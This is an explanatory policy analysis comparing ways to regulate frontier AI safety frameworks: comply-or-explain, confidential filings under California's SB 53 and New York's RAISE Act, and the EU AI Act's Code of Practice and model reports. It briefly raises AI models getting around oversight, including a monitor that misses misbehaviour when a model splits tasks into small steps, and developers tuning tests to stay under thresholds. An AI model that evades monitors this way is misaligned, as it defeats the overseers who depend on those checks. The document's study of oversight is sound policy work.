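The Act's duty to justify material changes is somewhat closer to comply or explain. But the baseline is the developer's own previous text, so a developer that starts with a weak framework and never changes it has nothing to justify.

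In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out how the companies would manage severe risks. If a company's approach changed, it would publish an update with its reasons. The commitments therefore have two of the main parts of comply or explain, a shared baseline and a duty to explain. But they are voluntary, so a company that stops giving reasons breaks a promise but not the law. The EU's arrangement is different because developers that don't follow its Code of Practice can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

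### Three premises of the case for AI

The argument for applying the full design to safety frameworks depends on three premises:

1. A credible standard exists, and it is precise enough for readers to recognise a departure.
2. Outsiders can tell good explanations from bad ones.
3. Someone with power over the developer reads the explanations and acts on them.

If all three hold, developers can depart from the standard when they have a good reason and come under pressure to follow it when they don't, without an official having to approve anything.

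The first premise was easier to satisfy in Cadbury's time. His committee described its Code as a close reflection of existing best practice, so it mostly had to write down what well-run companies already did. AI developers agree less on best practice, even on whether crossing a threshold should trigger binding safeguards. Whoever wrote the standard would have to choose between their practices, and the companies with weaker ones would object. The standard would also have to be precise, because every developer could claim to comply with one that only called for "appropriate" thresholds.

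The standard would also date quickly. The FRC went six years between its 2018 and 2024 Codes, and an AI standard that old would be obsolete. But this is the best reason to allow departures. A developer that invents a better test for cyber capabilities could use it immediately and explain why, instead of running the old one until somebody updated the standard.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested a way to decide where such flexibility is worthwhile. For each provision, they compared how often companies gave specific explanations with how often they gave none. They thought little would be lost by making a provision compulsory if nearly all companies complied and the rest seldom explained why they had not. An AI standard could apply the same reasoning, for example by making rules on incident reporting compulsory and allowing more freedom over test methods.

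The second premise is only partly true for AI. Anyone can check how long a chair has been on a board. But if a developer explains that models below its threshold give attackers little help, readers need the test results to judge that claim, and the developer decides how much of them to publish.

The FRC's March 2026 guidance could help readers catch empty explanations. Under it, companies should give the background to a departure, make a convincing case for the alternative, describe the risks and how they are addressing them, say whether the departure is temporary, and write all this clearly. A detailed explanation can still be false, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would give developers some reason to be truthful.

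The third premise is the weakest. British shareholders can vote directors out or sell their shares, yet they mostly ignored the explanations until a company lost money. The people who read AI frameworks most closely are researchers, journalists and campaigners, who have no votes. When xAI explained that its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model, these readers could criticize the reason but couldn't make the company defend it.

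Relying on the developers' own shareholders to do the job probably wouldn't solve this. Bad governance at Morrison cost its shareholders money, which eventually gave them a reason to act. A weak cyber threshold mostly endangers people other than the developer's shareholders, while the safeguards cost the developer money and may delay its products. If MacNeil and Li are right about how investors behave, shareholders will be especially forgiving while the developer is growing fast. Large customers or insurers might make better judges, since they could lose money in an attack, but they would need a contract the developer wanted to keep and the expertise to evaluate its framework.

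Britain's experience still offers supporters of the design some encouragement. The Code seems to have changed companies mainly by getting them to comply, even though their explanations stayed poor. The FRC dislikes this kind of box-ticking because a board structure that suits one company may be wrong for another. It would be less of a problem in AI, because the public would get most of the benefit of a sound cyber threshold even if a developer adopted it just to avoid writing an explanation.

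Compliance would be harder for an AI developer, however. A listed company can usually appoint another non-executive director without much trouble, but a developer that accepts a lower threshold may have to hold back its best model for months while competitors release theirs. It would therefore be more tempted not to comply, and it could easily write a vague paragraph of explanation instead.

Comply or explain would require fairly little work from government compared with full approval. A public body would need experts to write the standard and keep it current, but it wouldn't have to decide on each framework before a deadline. The FRC's annual review covers 100 companies. An equivalent body for AI could read all twelve existing frameworks every year and publish criticism of the worst explanations, though it would have little leverage beyond that.

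### The ten-grid threshold with a published default

If the standard set its cyber threshold at automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended company, the fictional developer would have to declare that its ten-grid threshold departs from the standard. It might write that its board considers the higher threshold better suited to the company's circumstances. Many British companies gave explanations no better than this for years. Even this poor explanation would meet the requirement, so the developer could release the model in two weeks without special safeguards.

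The public would still learn of the flaw without having to search the framework for it, because the developer would have pointed it out. If the developer published the framework long before the model, critics would have had months to campaign against the threshold. If the rule included the FRC's criteria, the developer would also have to describe the risks of departing. But as at Morrison, pressure might force a change only after the damage was done.

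A more careful developer could avoid even this embarrassment by adopting the standard's threshold word for word and pairing it with an impossibly hard test. Unless the standard also specified the test, the developer could report full compliance and have nothing to explain.

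## Confidential filing with the regulator

Under confidential filing, a developer sends the regulator material that the public doesn't see, such as an unredacted framework or an assessment of a model that only its own staff use. Developers have reasons to say little in public, because some details would help competitors and others would help attackers. The regulator doesn't have to respond, and the developer can carry on without a reply. A regulator with full approval power might read the same file, but the developer would have to wait for its answer.

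### Sending, keeping and handing over

A law can get documents to officials in several ways. Under a duty to send, the developer delivers a document on a schedule or after some event, without being asked. Officials may therefore learn of a problem they hadn't thought to look for. A duty to keep only requires the developer to store the document, which preserves evidence for a later investigation, but no official reads it before then. A right to demand lets officials require the developer to hand over a document. This saves the government a lot of routine paperwork, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

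Under the original RAISE Act in New York, a developer had to publish its safety protocol, with redactions, and send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Either could then demand the fuller text, and the developer could withhold only what federal law required it to. The March 2026 amendment, New York Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed those provisions. New York developers must now keep the unredacted version for five years, as developers in California must.

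A prosecutor can still use general investigative powers, as California's Attorney General did when he subpoenaed OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the Attorney General wanted more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. But he issued the subpoena only after the attack on Hugging Face, and by his own account he learned little from it.

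### California's summaries of internal-use risk

SB 53's main confidential filing covers models that developers use internally. By default, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this use every three months. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing, without needing its approval.

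The Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so it doesn't require test results, model names or a description of the safeguards. It also requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that has made none has nothing to summarise. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, so skipping a promised assessment would violate the framework. But Cal OES might not be able to tell whether the developer had promised the missing assessment.

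An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. Legislators removed that requirement and had developers send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. A California Assembly committee analysis lists this change among several that softened the bill.

Cal OES must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. Cal OES must review the critical safety incident reports that developers send, but no one has to review the summaries. From January 2027 Cal OES must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the report doesn't have to mention the summaries.

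Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the Act doesn't include the internal-use summaries in this permission. Cal OES, which receives the summaries, could argue that a prosecutor has a need to know, but a cautious official might well decide not to risk sharing them. The Attorney General may therefore never see the summaries, even though only that office can sue a developer for filing a bad one or breaking its framework.

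Whistleblowers could help by telling the Attorney General that a summary left out a serious problem. The Attorney General would then have to get the summary to check.

### New York's filings

New York's large developers will send similar summaries to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The summaries are again due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. These changes fix two of the weaknesses in California's version.

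The amendment may have introduced a drafting error. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421 from New York's public-records law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the reference. A court would probably read the exemption as they intended, but a journalist who requested the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them. A summary that the office passes to another agency has its own exemption.

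Developers must also file the disclosure statement on their identity, owners and contacts. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. The office can fine them $1,000 a day for not filing it or for leaving false information uncorrected, and will publish a list of the developers that have filed. One of the contacts must be responsible for receiving the office's inquiries, though the Act doesn't say that anyone has to answer them.

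The office can obtain more through its rulemaking power. The amendment specifically allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The Act's permission to redact covers documents that a developer publishes, so the office could plausibly ask for the full text. That would restore some of what the amendment removed, and the office wouldn't need to suspect anything first. Its annual report, due from 2028, can also cover anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe in general terms what the summaries contained.

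### The agencies so far

Cal OES has opened an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer on the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by the end of September 2026, if it had made any assessments. Cal OES doesn't appear to have published how many summaries it has received, and the Act doesn't require it to.

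It is also unclear who reads the filings. A California Senate budget document says that Cal OES coordinates disaster response, manages state and federal grants and has a proposed budget of $3 billion. It lists nine divisions, none of them for AI. Cal OES also oversees a cybersecurity centre, which is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights, but the centre's staff may be less prepared to judge whether a developer has good evidence that its model won't get around oversight. Cal OES does have at least one person who knows the subject, since a member of the writing group for *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out laws like SB 53, now works there.

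No filings with New York's office are required until the state's law takes effect in January. The law firm Davis Polk described the office as "as-yet-unnamed".

### Private detail and public checking

The best argument for confidential filing is that the information most useful to a regulator is often the most dangerous to publish. Suppose a developer finds that its monitoring software misses a model's misbehaviour when the model splits a task into small steps. The regulator should know this, but publishing it would teach attackers how to avoid the monitor. SB 53 allows developers to redact such information from what they publish, and confidential filing would let them send the redacted material to the regulator.

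In California, the public gave up access to the assessments, but the state got only summaries in exchange, in whatever detail the developer chooses. Cal OES could add questions to the portal's form, but the Act doesn't clearly give it the power to make developers answer them.

Confidentiality also protects the regulator from criticism. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, it could point to published documents, and OpenAI had to respond in public. Outsiders can't do this with a confidential summary, and they can't tell whether an official has read or understood it. A similar problem arises with the model reports that go to the EU's AI Office.

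For example, KQED reported that, according to OpenAI, the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The summaries exist largely because of models like this. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta has since called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. If he is right, a candid assessment from earlier in the year might have mentioned those practices, and a careful reader at Cal OES could have asked about them. The public cannot know whether either happened.

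According to Mission Local, the attack fell below the threshold for an incident report, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. In this case, people learned more from publication than from the state's confidential channel.

A regulator could reduce the problem without publishing the documents by listing who filed and when, how many filings its staff read, and how many led to further questions. Developers could also publish a redacted version of everything they file, so outsiders would at least know which subjects the private version covers. Neither state requires this for its internal-use summaries.

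### Reading, questioning and acting

Supporters of confidential filing can argue that it gives a regulator leverage even if the regulator never replies. A company that must tell the state about a risk has to think about it first. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so a false summary could cost the company up to $1 million. A filing also records what the company knew, which could hurt the company in a later lawsuit if it knew of a danger and did nothing.

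These effects are real, but they are weak if the company doubts that anyone reads its filings. Filing could even help a careless company, which could say after an accident that it had told the state about the risk and the state hadn't objected.

*Trust but Verify* says the Act empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI's reading is closer to the text for the internal-use summaries, because Cal OES receives a company's account of its own risks but has no stated power under the Act to test it.

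Confidential filings would give a regulator little leverage unless it had a duty to read each one by a deadline and staff who could understand them. The reading wouldn't be a huge job, since all twelve companies with frameworks would produce only 48 summaries a year if they filed every quarter. The regulator would also need the power to question the company and see the evidence behind a summary, because a summary can be accurate and still leave out the most important result. And it would need some power to act on the answers, even if only to refer the case to a prosecutor or order a short delay.

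California is considering some of this. In September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked for advice on having independent organisations verify companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and on widening the definition of a reportable incident. The November recommendations included independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown power would greatly increase the state's leverage, but it wouldn't require anyone to read the summaries.

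### Silicon Valley Bank

US bank examiners already have all of these powers. They read banks' internal records, question managers and can order changes, while keeping findings and ratings confidential. They still failed to act in time at Silicon Valley Bank, which had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew about $42 billion in a day.

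The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and published the results that April. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They then planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did find problems, they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

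According to the review, the bank's model showed in April 2022 that interest-rate risk exceeded the bank's limits. The bank then changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money there, which lowered the risk shown by the model without reducing the actual risk. An AI developer could similarly change a test until its model no longer crossed the threshold. A regulator that received only a summary of the results would have little chance of noticing.

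The secrecy also meant that nobody outside could ask the Federal Reserve why so many findings were still open. Bank regulators have a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a bad rating could start a run on a bank. AI developers don't have depositors who might panic, so they need other reasons for secrecy, and those reasons rarely justify withholding a whole document.

### The ten-grid threshold in a confidential file

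California's confidential filings wouldn't stop the fictional developer, because they cover the risks of using the model inside the company and the danger here comes from selling it to attackers. Even if a summary mentioned the model's abilities, a quarterly filing date has only about a 15 percent chance of falling within the two weeks before release.

New York's office could require the developer to send its full framework, but this wouldn't reveal much, because the ten-grid threshold is already in the public version. The test results would be more useful. If the developer had to file them two weeks before release, a competent official would see that the model can automate attacks on ordinary companies, and could call the developer and ask it to reconsider. If the developer refused, the official could tell the Attorney General, but the Attorney General would find that the developer had followed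 its framework and filed honest results, so the release would go ahead.

Confidentiality rules could also prevent the official from warning companies to strengthen their defences before the release. A security researcher who found the same results on a website could give that warning. For this developer, a private filing that replaced publication would be worse than publication alone.

Confidential filing would do more against a developer that hid the flaw better. Suppose the threshold looked sensible, but the developer tested its model without the hacking tools that any attacker would give it, and redacted the test setup on security grounds. Outsiders would see only a reassuring score. An official with the full file could spot the missing tools and ask for another test, though the developer could decline and release the model anyway.

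## Codes of practice endorsed by the regulator

An endorsed code of practice can give officials the standard they need to hold a developer to when they find a weak test in a confidential file. The regulator approves a common code in advance and treats a developer that follows it as complying with the law. A developer can usually comply in another way, but it must then convince the regulator or a court that its approach is good enough. Under comply or explain, it would only have to publish its reasons for departing from the code.

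The regulator approves the code, not any company's framework, so a developer can sign the code, write its framework and release a model without any official having approved the framework. The regulator makes one decision for the whole industry instead of twelve, but that decision gives little information about a particular framework if the code leaves the hard choices to developers.

### What the EU AI Act gives signatories

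Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Neither article specifies how much testing or mitigation is enough. The Act leaves that to codes of practice and to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

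Codes and standards have different legal effects. The wording of Article 55(2), which myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces, offers developers three routes:

- They may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.
- They may follow a harmonised standard, which gives them a "presumption of conformity" on the obligations it covers.
- Otherwise they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

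A presumption of conformity means authorities must treat the developer as complying unless they can prove otherwise. An FAQ from the European Commission calls this benefit "unique to harmonised standards". A developer that relies on a code has evidence in its favour, but the Commission can still find it insufficient. The Code's list of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

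Many summaries confuse the two. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the Code offered a presumption of conformity and that this was a strong incentive to sign. LexisNexis makes the same mistake in its legal guidance. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, has since clarified that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant the presumption. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act.

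Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission also takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The difference between reliance and presumption may therefore matter little in a routine year, but it would matter after an accident, because a signatory that had followed every measure could still be accused of not doing enough.

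### Drafting and approval

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that autumn. The Office appointed 13 independent experts, most of them from computer science or AI governance research, to chair the working groups and write the text. The chairs worked unpaid and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, taking comments on each. They didn't need consensus and adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

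Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. They had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly met the chairs in four large online meetings where few people could speak.

Under Article 56 of the Act, the Code was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules, which gave developers a good reason to cooperate. The chairs finished the Code on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their approvals on 1 August. The quick approval suggests that the text was already acceptable to the Commission and the main developers.

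The EU calls this an adequacy assessment, but it is a check of whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code* records that the Commission concluded the code covers them. Nobody assessed whether a particular company's framework would keep risk acceptably low. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Commission makes the adequacy assessment itself after considering the Board's opinion.

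### Signatories and refusers

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns safety frameworks. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The list does not include Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

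A company that hasn't signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. These companies can also expect more requests for information and model access than signatories get, because the AI Office knows less about their practices. Like signatories, they don't need anyone's approval before a release.

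Signatories can withdraw at any time but would still have to comply with the Act. It is too early to know how much weight the Commission will give to a signature in a dispute because, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, its enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026.

### Standards and revisions so far

No developer can yet get a presumption of conformity for its safety framework, because no harmonised standard covers such frameworks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) aimed to have their main AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, but these are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission is holding back standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first, as MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports.

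The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Until then, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office discusses how to apply the existing text. The safety chapter was on its agenda in July 2026 (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). An updated Code wouldn't bind existing signatories automatically. The Commission would invite them to sign again, and a company could refuse to sign a stricter version.

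### British safety codes and American privacy programmes

Britain has used endorsed codes for workplace safety since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can approve a code of practical guidance with a minister's consent. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. But if a prosecutor shows that an employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach of the underlying law as proved unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way.

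For example, an approved code covers the control of legionella, a bacterium that can spread from cooling towers and cause fatal pneumonia. An employer may use a different method from the code's, but if prosecuted, it must prove that its method met the legal standard. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove from scratch how a cooling tower should be run. This would help in AI, where experts could argue for weeks over whether a cyber threshold was reasonable.

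Fatal injuries to employees in Britain have fallen by more than three quarters since 1974. The codes may have contributed, but Britain also lost most of its mining and much of its heavy industry, and the Act brought many other changes. HSE has been slow to update the codes. In 2011 Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk researcher who reviewed safety law for the government, recommended that HSE re-examine all of them, and HSE then revised, merged or withdrew several.

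The US rule on children's online privacy gives more protection to companies that follow a code. It requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data. An industry group can write guidelines and submit them for approval to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has 180 days to decide. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the rule does, and the group must review each member at least once a year. The FTC deems a company that follows approved guidelines to comply with the rule, which is known as a safe harbour.

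The record of these programmes is mixed at best. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe, which ran one of them, had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of companies that displayed its privacy seals. In 2017 New York's Attorney General settled with TRUSTe over inadequate checks for tracking software on children's sites. In 2021 another programme, Aristotle, lost its place on the approved list after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. These programmes depend on fees from the companies they check, so they can lose customers by being strict. The FTC had approved sound guidelines in each case, but its approval couldn't guarantee that the programmes would enforce them.

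| Instrument | Who usually writes it | A company that follows it | A company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Experts whom the AI Office appoints | Has evidence of compliance | Must show the Commission adequate alternative means |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Has a presumption of conformity | Can rely on a code until a standard is published, or show alternative means |
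| UK approved code | HSE | Has strong practical protection but no formal immunity | Must prove in court that it complied another way |
| US children's privacy programme | An industry group | Has a safe harbour | Must comply with the rule directly |

### Objections to endorsed codes

Companies that help to write a code may weaken it for everyone. The third draft of the EU Code would have committed larger signatories to share their best practices for evaluating models. It would also have committed signatories to work towards security meant to resist the most capable state hackers. The final Code included neither commitment, according to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025). Verfassungsblog (2025) published a complaint that the drafting lacked the structured rules used for harmonised standards.

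Defenders of the process can answer that developers know the technology best and that independent experts controlled the text. But the adequacy assessment is only a partial safeguard against industry influence, because it should catch a code that omits a legal duty but is less likely to catch one that covers every duty weakly. Standard-setting has critics too, and the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry into how the EU adopts AI standards.

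Companies may also treat a code as the most they need to do. If the Commission mostly checks whether signatories follow the Code, a company gains little legal protection by going further. The usual reply is that the Code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, which should become more demanding as the science improves. CSET also judged in 2025 that the Code went far beyond what companies were then doing. If most of the industry had been well below the Code's requirements, meeting them would be an improvement even if no company went further.

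The law firm Paul Weiss raised a different problem in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, which said that the final text had less detail on what a framework should contain and relied more on general principles, so companies lacked clarity about what to do. Vague wording has some advantages, since a precise test might be obsolete within months and the word "appropriate" lets the AI Office ask for more over time. But it also removes much of the saving in work, because the regulator has to interpret each vague term again for every company, when it had hoped to settle hard questions once for the whole industry. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, concluded that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

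Revision every two years is slow for this industry. OpenAI announced a model at its Critical cyber threshold less than 14 months after the Code came out. The AI Office can issue guidance between reviews and may propose a faster way to update the text, and signatories must keep their own frameworks current. These are reasonable solutions for test methods, which developers can improve themselves, but less convincing for a new duty that costs money, because guidance can clarify the Code but can't easily add to it.

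### The ten-grid threshold under an endorsed code

Suppose the fictional developer signs the safety and security chapter. It must assess cyber offence, one of four risks every signatory has to consider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it must also define and justify measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached. A threshold of ten power grids is measurable, and no model has reached it. The Code also requires a safety margin, so the developer could promise to act at eight grids.

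The rest of the chapter is harder for the developer, which has to write realistic scenarios of harm and estimate their likelihood and severity. Honest scenarios would include criminals attacking ordinary companies, since the developer found in its own tests that its model can automate such attacks. The developer would then have to explain why it considers this risk acceptable. As CSET notes, developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, so the board could simply declare itself satisfied.

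The AI Office could reply that this framework is not state of the art, citing OpenAI's Tier 2 as evidence. It could add that the developer has failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires, whatever the Code allows. California can't make either argument under SB 53. But the developer doesn't need to win the argument before it releases the model, so unless the AI Office intervenes within two weeks, attackers will have the model while the dispute continues.

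The Code works better against a developer that adopts a sensible threshold but tests its model without the hacking tools attackers would use. Signatories must allow for the chance that their tests missed some of what a model can do. Leaving out obvious tools would be hard to reconcile with that duty, and an official could cite a specific measure the developer had broken.

A code with a fixed cyber threshold and British rules of evidence would make the original case even easier. The developer would have to prove that waiting for the loss of ten power grids protected the public as well as the code's threshold did, and it would almost certainly fail. The danger would then be a code that set the threshold too high, because every developer could follow it and the regulator would have to argue against a number it had approved.

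## Sending frameworks and model reports to the EU AI Office

Whether the AI Office can stop a weak framework from doing harm depends on what it learns before a release and what it can do afterwards. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter promises to send the office the full text of its framework and, for each model it releases, a model report on the risks, tests and safeguards. Like California's internal-use summaries, these filings are confidential, but they contain far more, and the office has strong powers to follow them up. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply to the framework or the model report.

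### One model's path to market

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within 14 days, after a model meets the Act's threshold or the developer learns that it will.

Next, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to confirm its framework by 28 days after the notice or 14 days before release, whichever comes first. "Confirmed" only means that the framework has the approvals the company's own governance rules require. The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text. A developer that uses all the time allowed could therefore deliver the framework about a week before release.

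A developer doesn't have to write a new framework for each model, but it must send the office any changed version within five business days of confirming it. The chapter doesn't clearly apply the 14-day rule to changes, so a developer could arguably loosen a threshold just before a release and tell the office a few days after the release.

The developer must also forecast in its framework when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached so far. This could give the office months of warning about a dangerous capability.

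Before release, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. If the risks aren't acceptable under its own criteria, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until they are.

The model report is due by the time the developer releases the model, and the developer may redact it only where national security law requires this. The developer may file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then immediately send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any news that changes the wider risk picture, but it may leave the test results for the full report.

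| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Without delay, and within 14 days |
| Confirm the framework | 28 days after the notice or 14 days before release, whichever is earlier |
| Send the framework, or a changed version | 5 business days after confirming it |
| Send the model report | By release |
| Send a late model report, with an interim report at once | Up to 15 business days after release |
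| Send an updated model report | 5 business days after confirming the update |
| Renew the report on a top model | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months after release |
| Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role, depending on the harm |
| Publish summaries | None |

### What a model report contains

The chapter requires a model report to include:

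- a description of the model's design, training, abilities and uses, the versions on offer, and how the developer intends it to behave
- a detailed justification of why its risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company decided to go ahead
- the risk estimates, with a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
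- all relevant test results, how testers ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one
- the safeguards against misuse and theft, and the known limits of the safeguards against misuse
- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part
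- developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a much cheaper training method or model reasoning that people find harder to read

The justification is the biggest advance on the state laws. In California, a developer has to describe its approach to thresholds and summarise its assessments, but does not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the EU chapter, the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but must defend that decision in writing to officials who can ask for more evidence. It must also state which conditions would prove the decision wrong, and update the report if any of them occurs.

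The random samples can also help officials judge whether a test was fair, which a score doesn't show, and Cal OES receives nothing comparable. An official who reads a transcript may notice that the model failed because it lacked an ordinary hacking tool, and can then ask for a larger set of samples.

### After release

The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new abilities or been involved in a serious incident. It must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing a deliberate change to a model already on sale.

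For its most capable models, a developer must send an updated report every six months anyway. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model poses no more risk than an older reference model.

The public sees much less. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards. SB 53 is stricter because it requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day of release.

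The chapter also has a gap for models that developers use only internally. Signatories promise to assess risk throughout development, but the model report is due only when they release a model. The models that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased one, so the office might have had no report on it. California's quarterly summaries contain little detail, but they at least cover such models.

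### Filing without asking permission

The chapter doesn't require the AI Office to approve a framework or a model report. For example, a developer can skip some of the work on a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model". If the reference model was released after the Code was published, one condition is that the AI Office has received its model report, but the office doesn't need to have read or agreed with it.

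The office's opinion affects the filing timetable only when it decides whether a developer is acting in good faith and may file late. If the office refuses, the developer must send the full report by release, but can still release the model without the office's agreement. Developers must also state in their frameworks whether input from governments affects their decisions, and they may answer that it doesn't.

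### What the AI Office can do about a report

The office's powers come from the AI Act, so they apply whether or not a developer has signed the Code. These powers legally belong to the Commission, which acts through the office.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets evaluators get access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, including any access that the developer's own employees have. It also lets the Commission make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the evaluation.

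Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards or order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

These procedures take time. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. But if there is a risk of serious harm, the implementing act lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It must base the order on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

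This is the closest the EU comes to a veto. The difference from full approval is that the release goes ahead unless the Commission finds the problem, makes a preliminary finding and issues an order.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Legislators postponed other parts of the AI Act when they amended it in July 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

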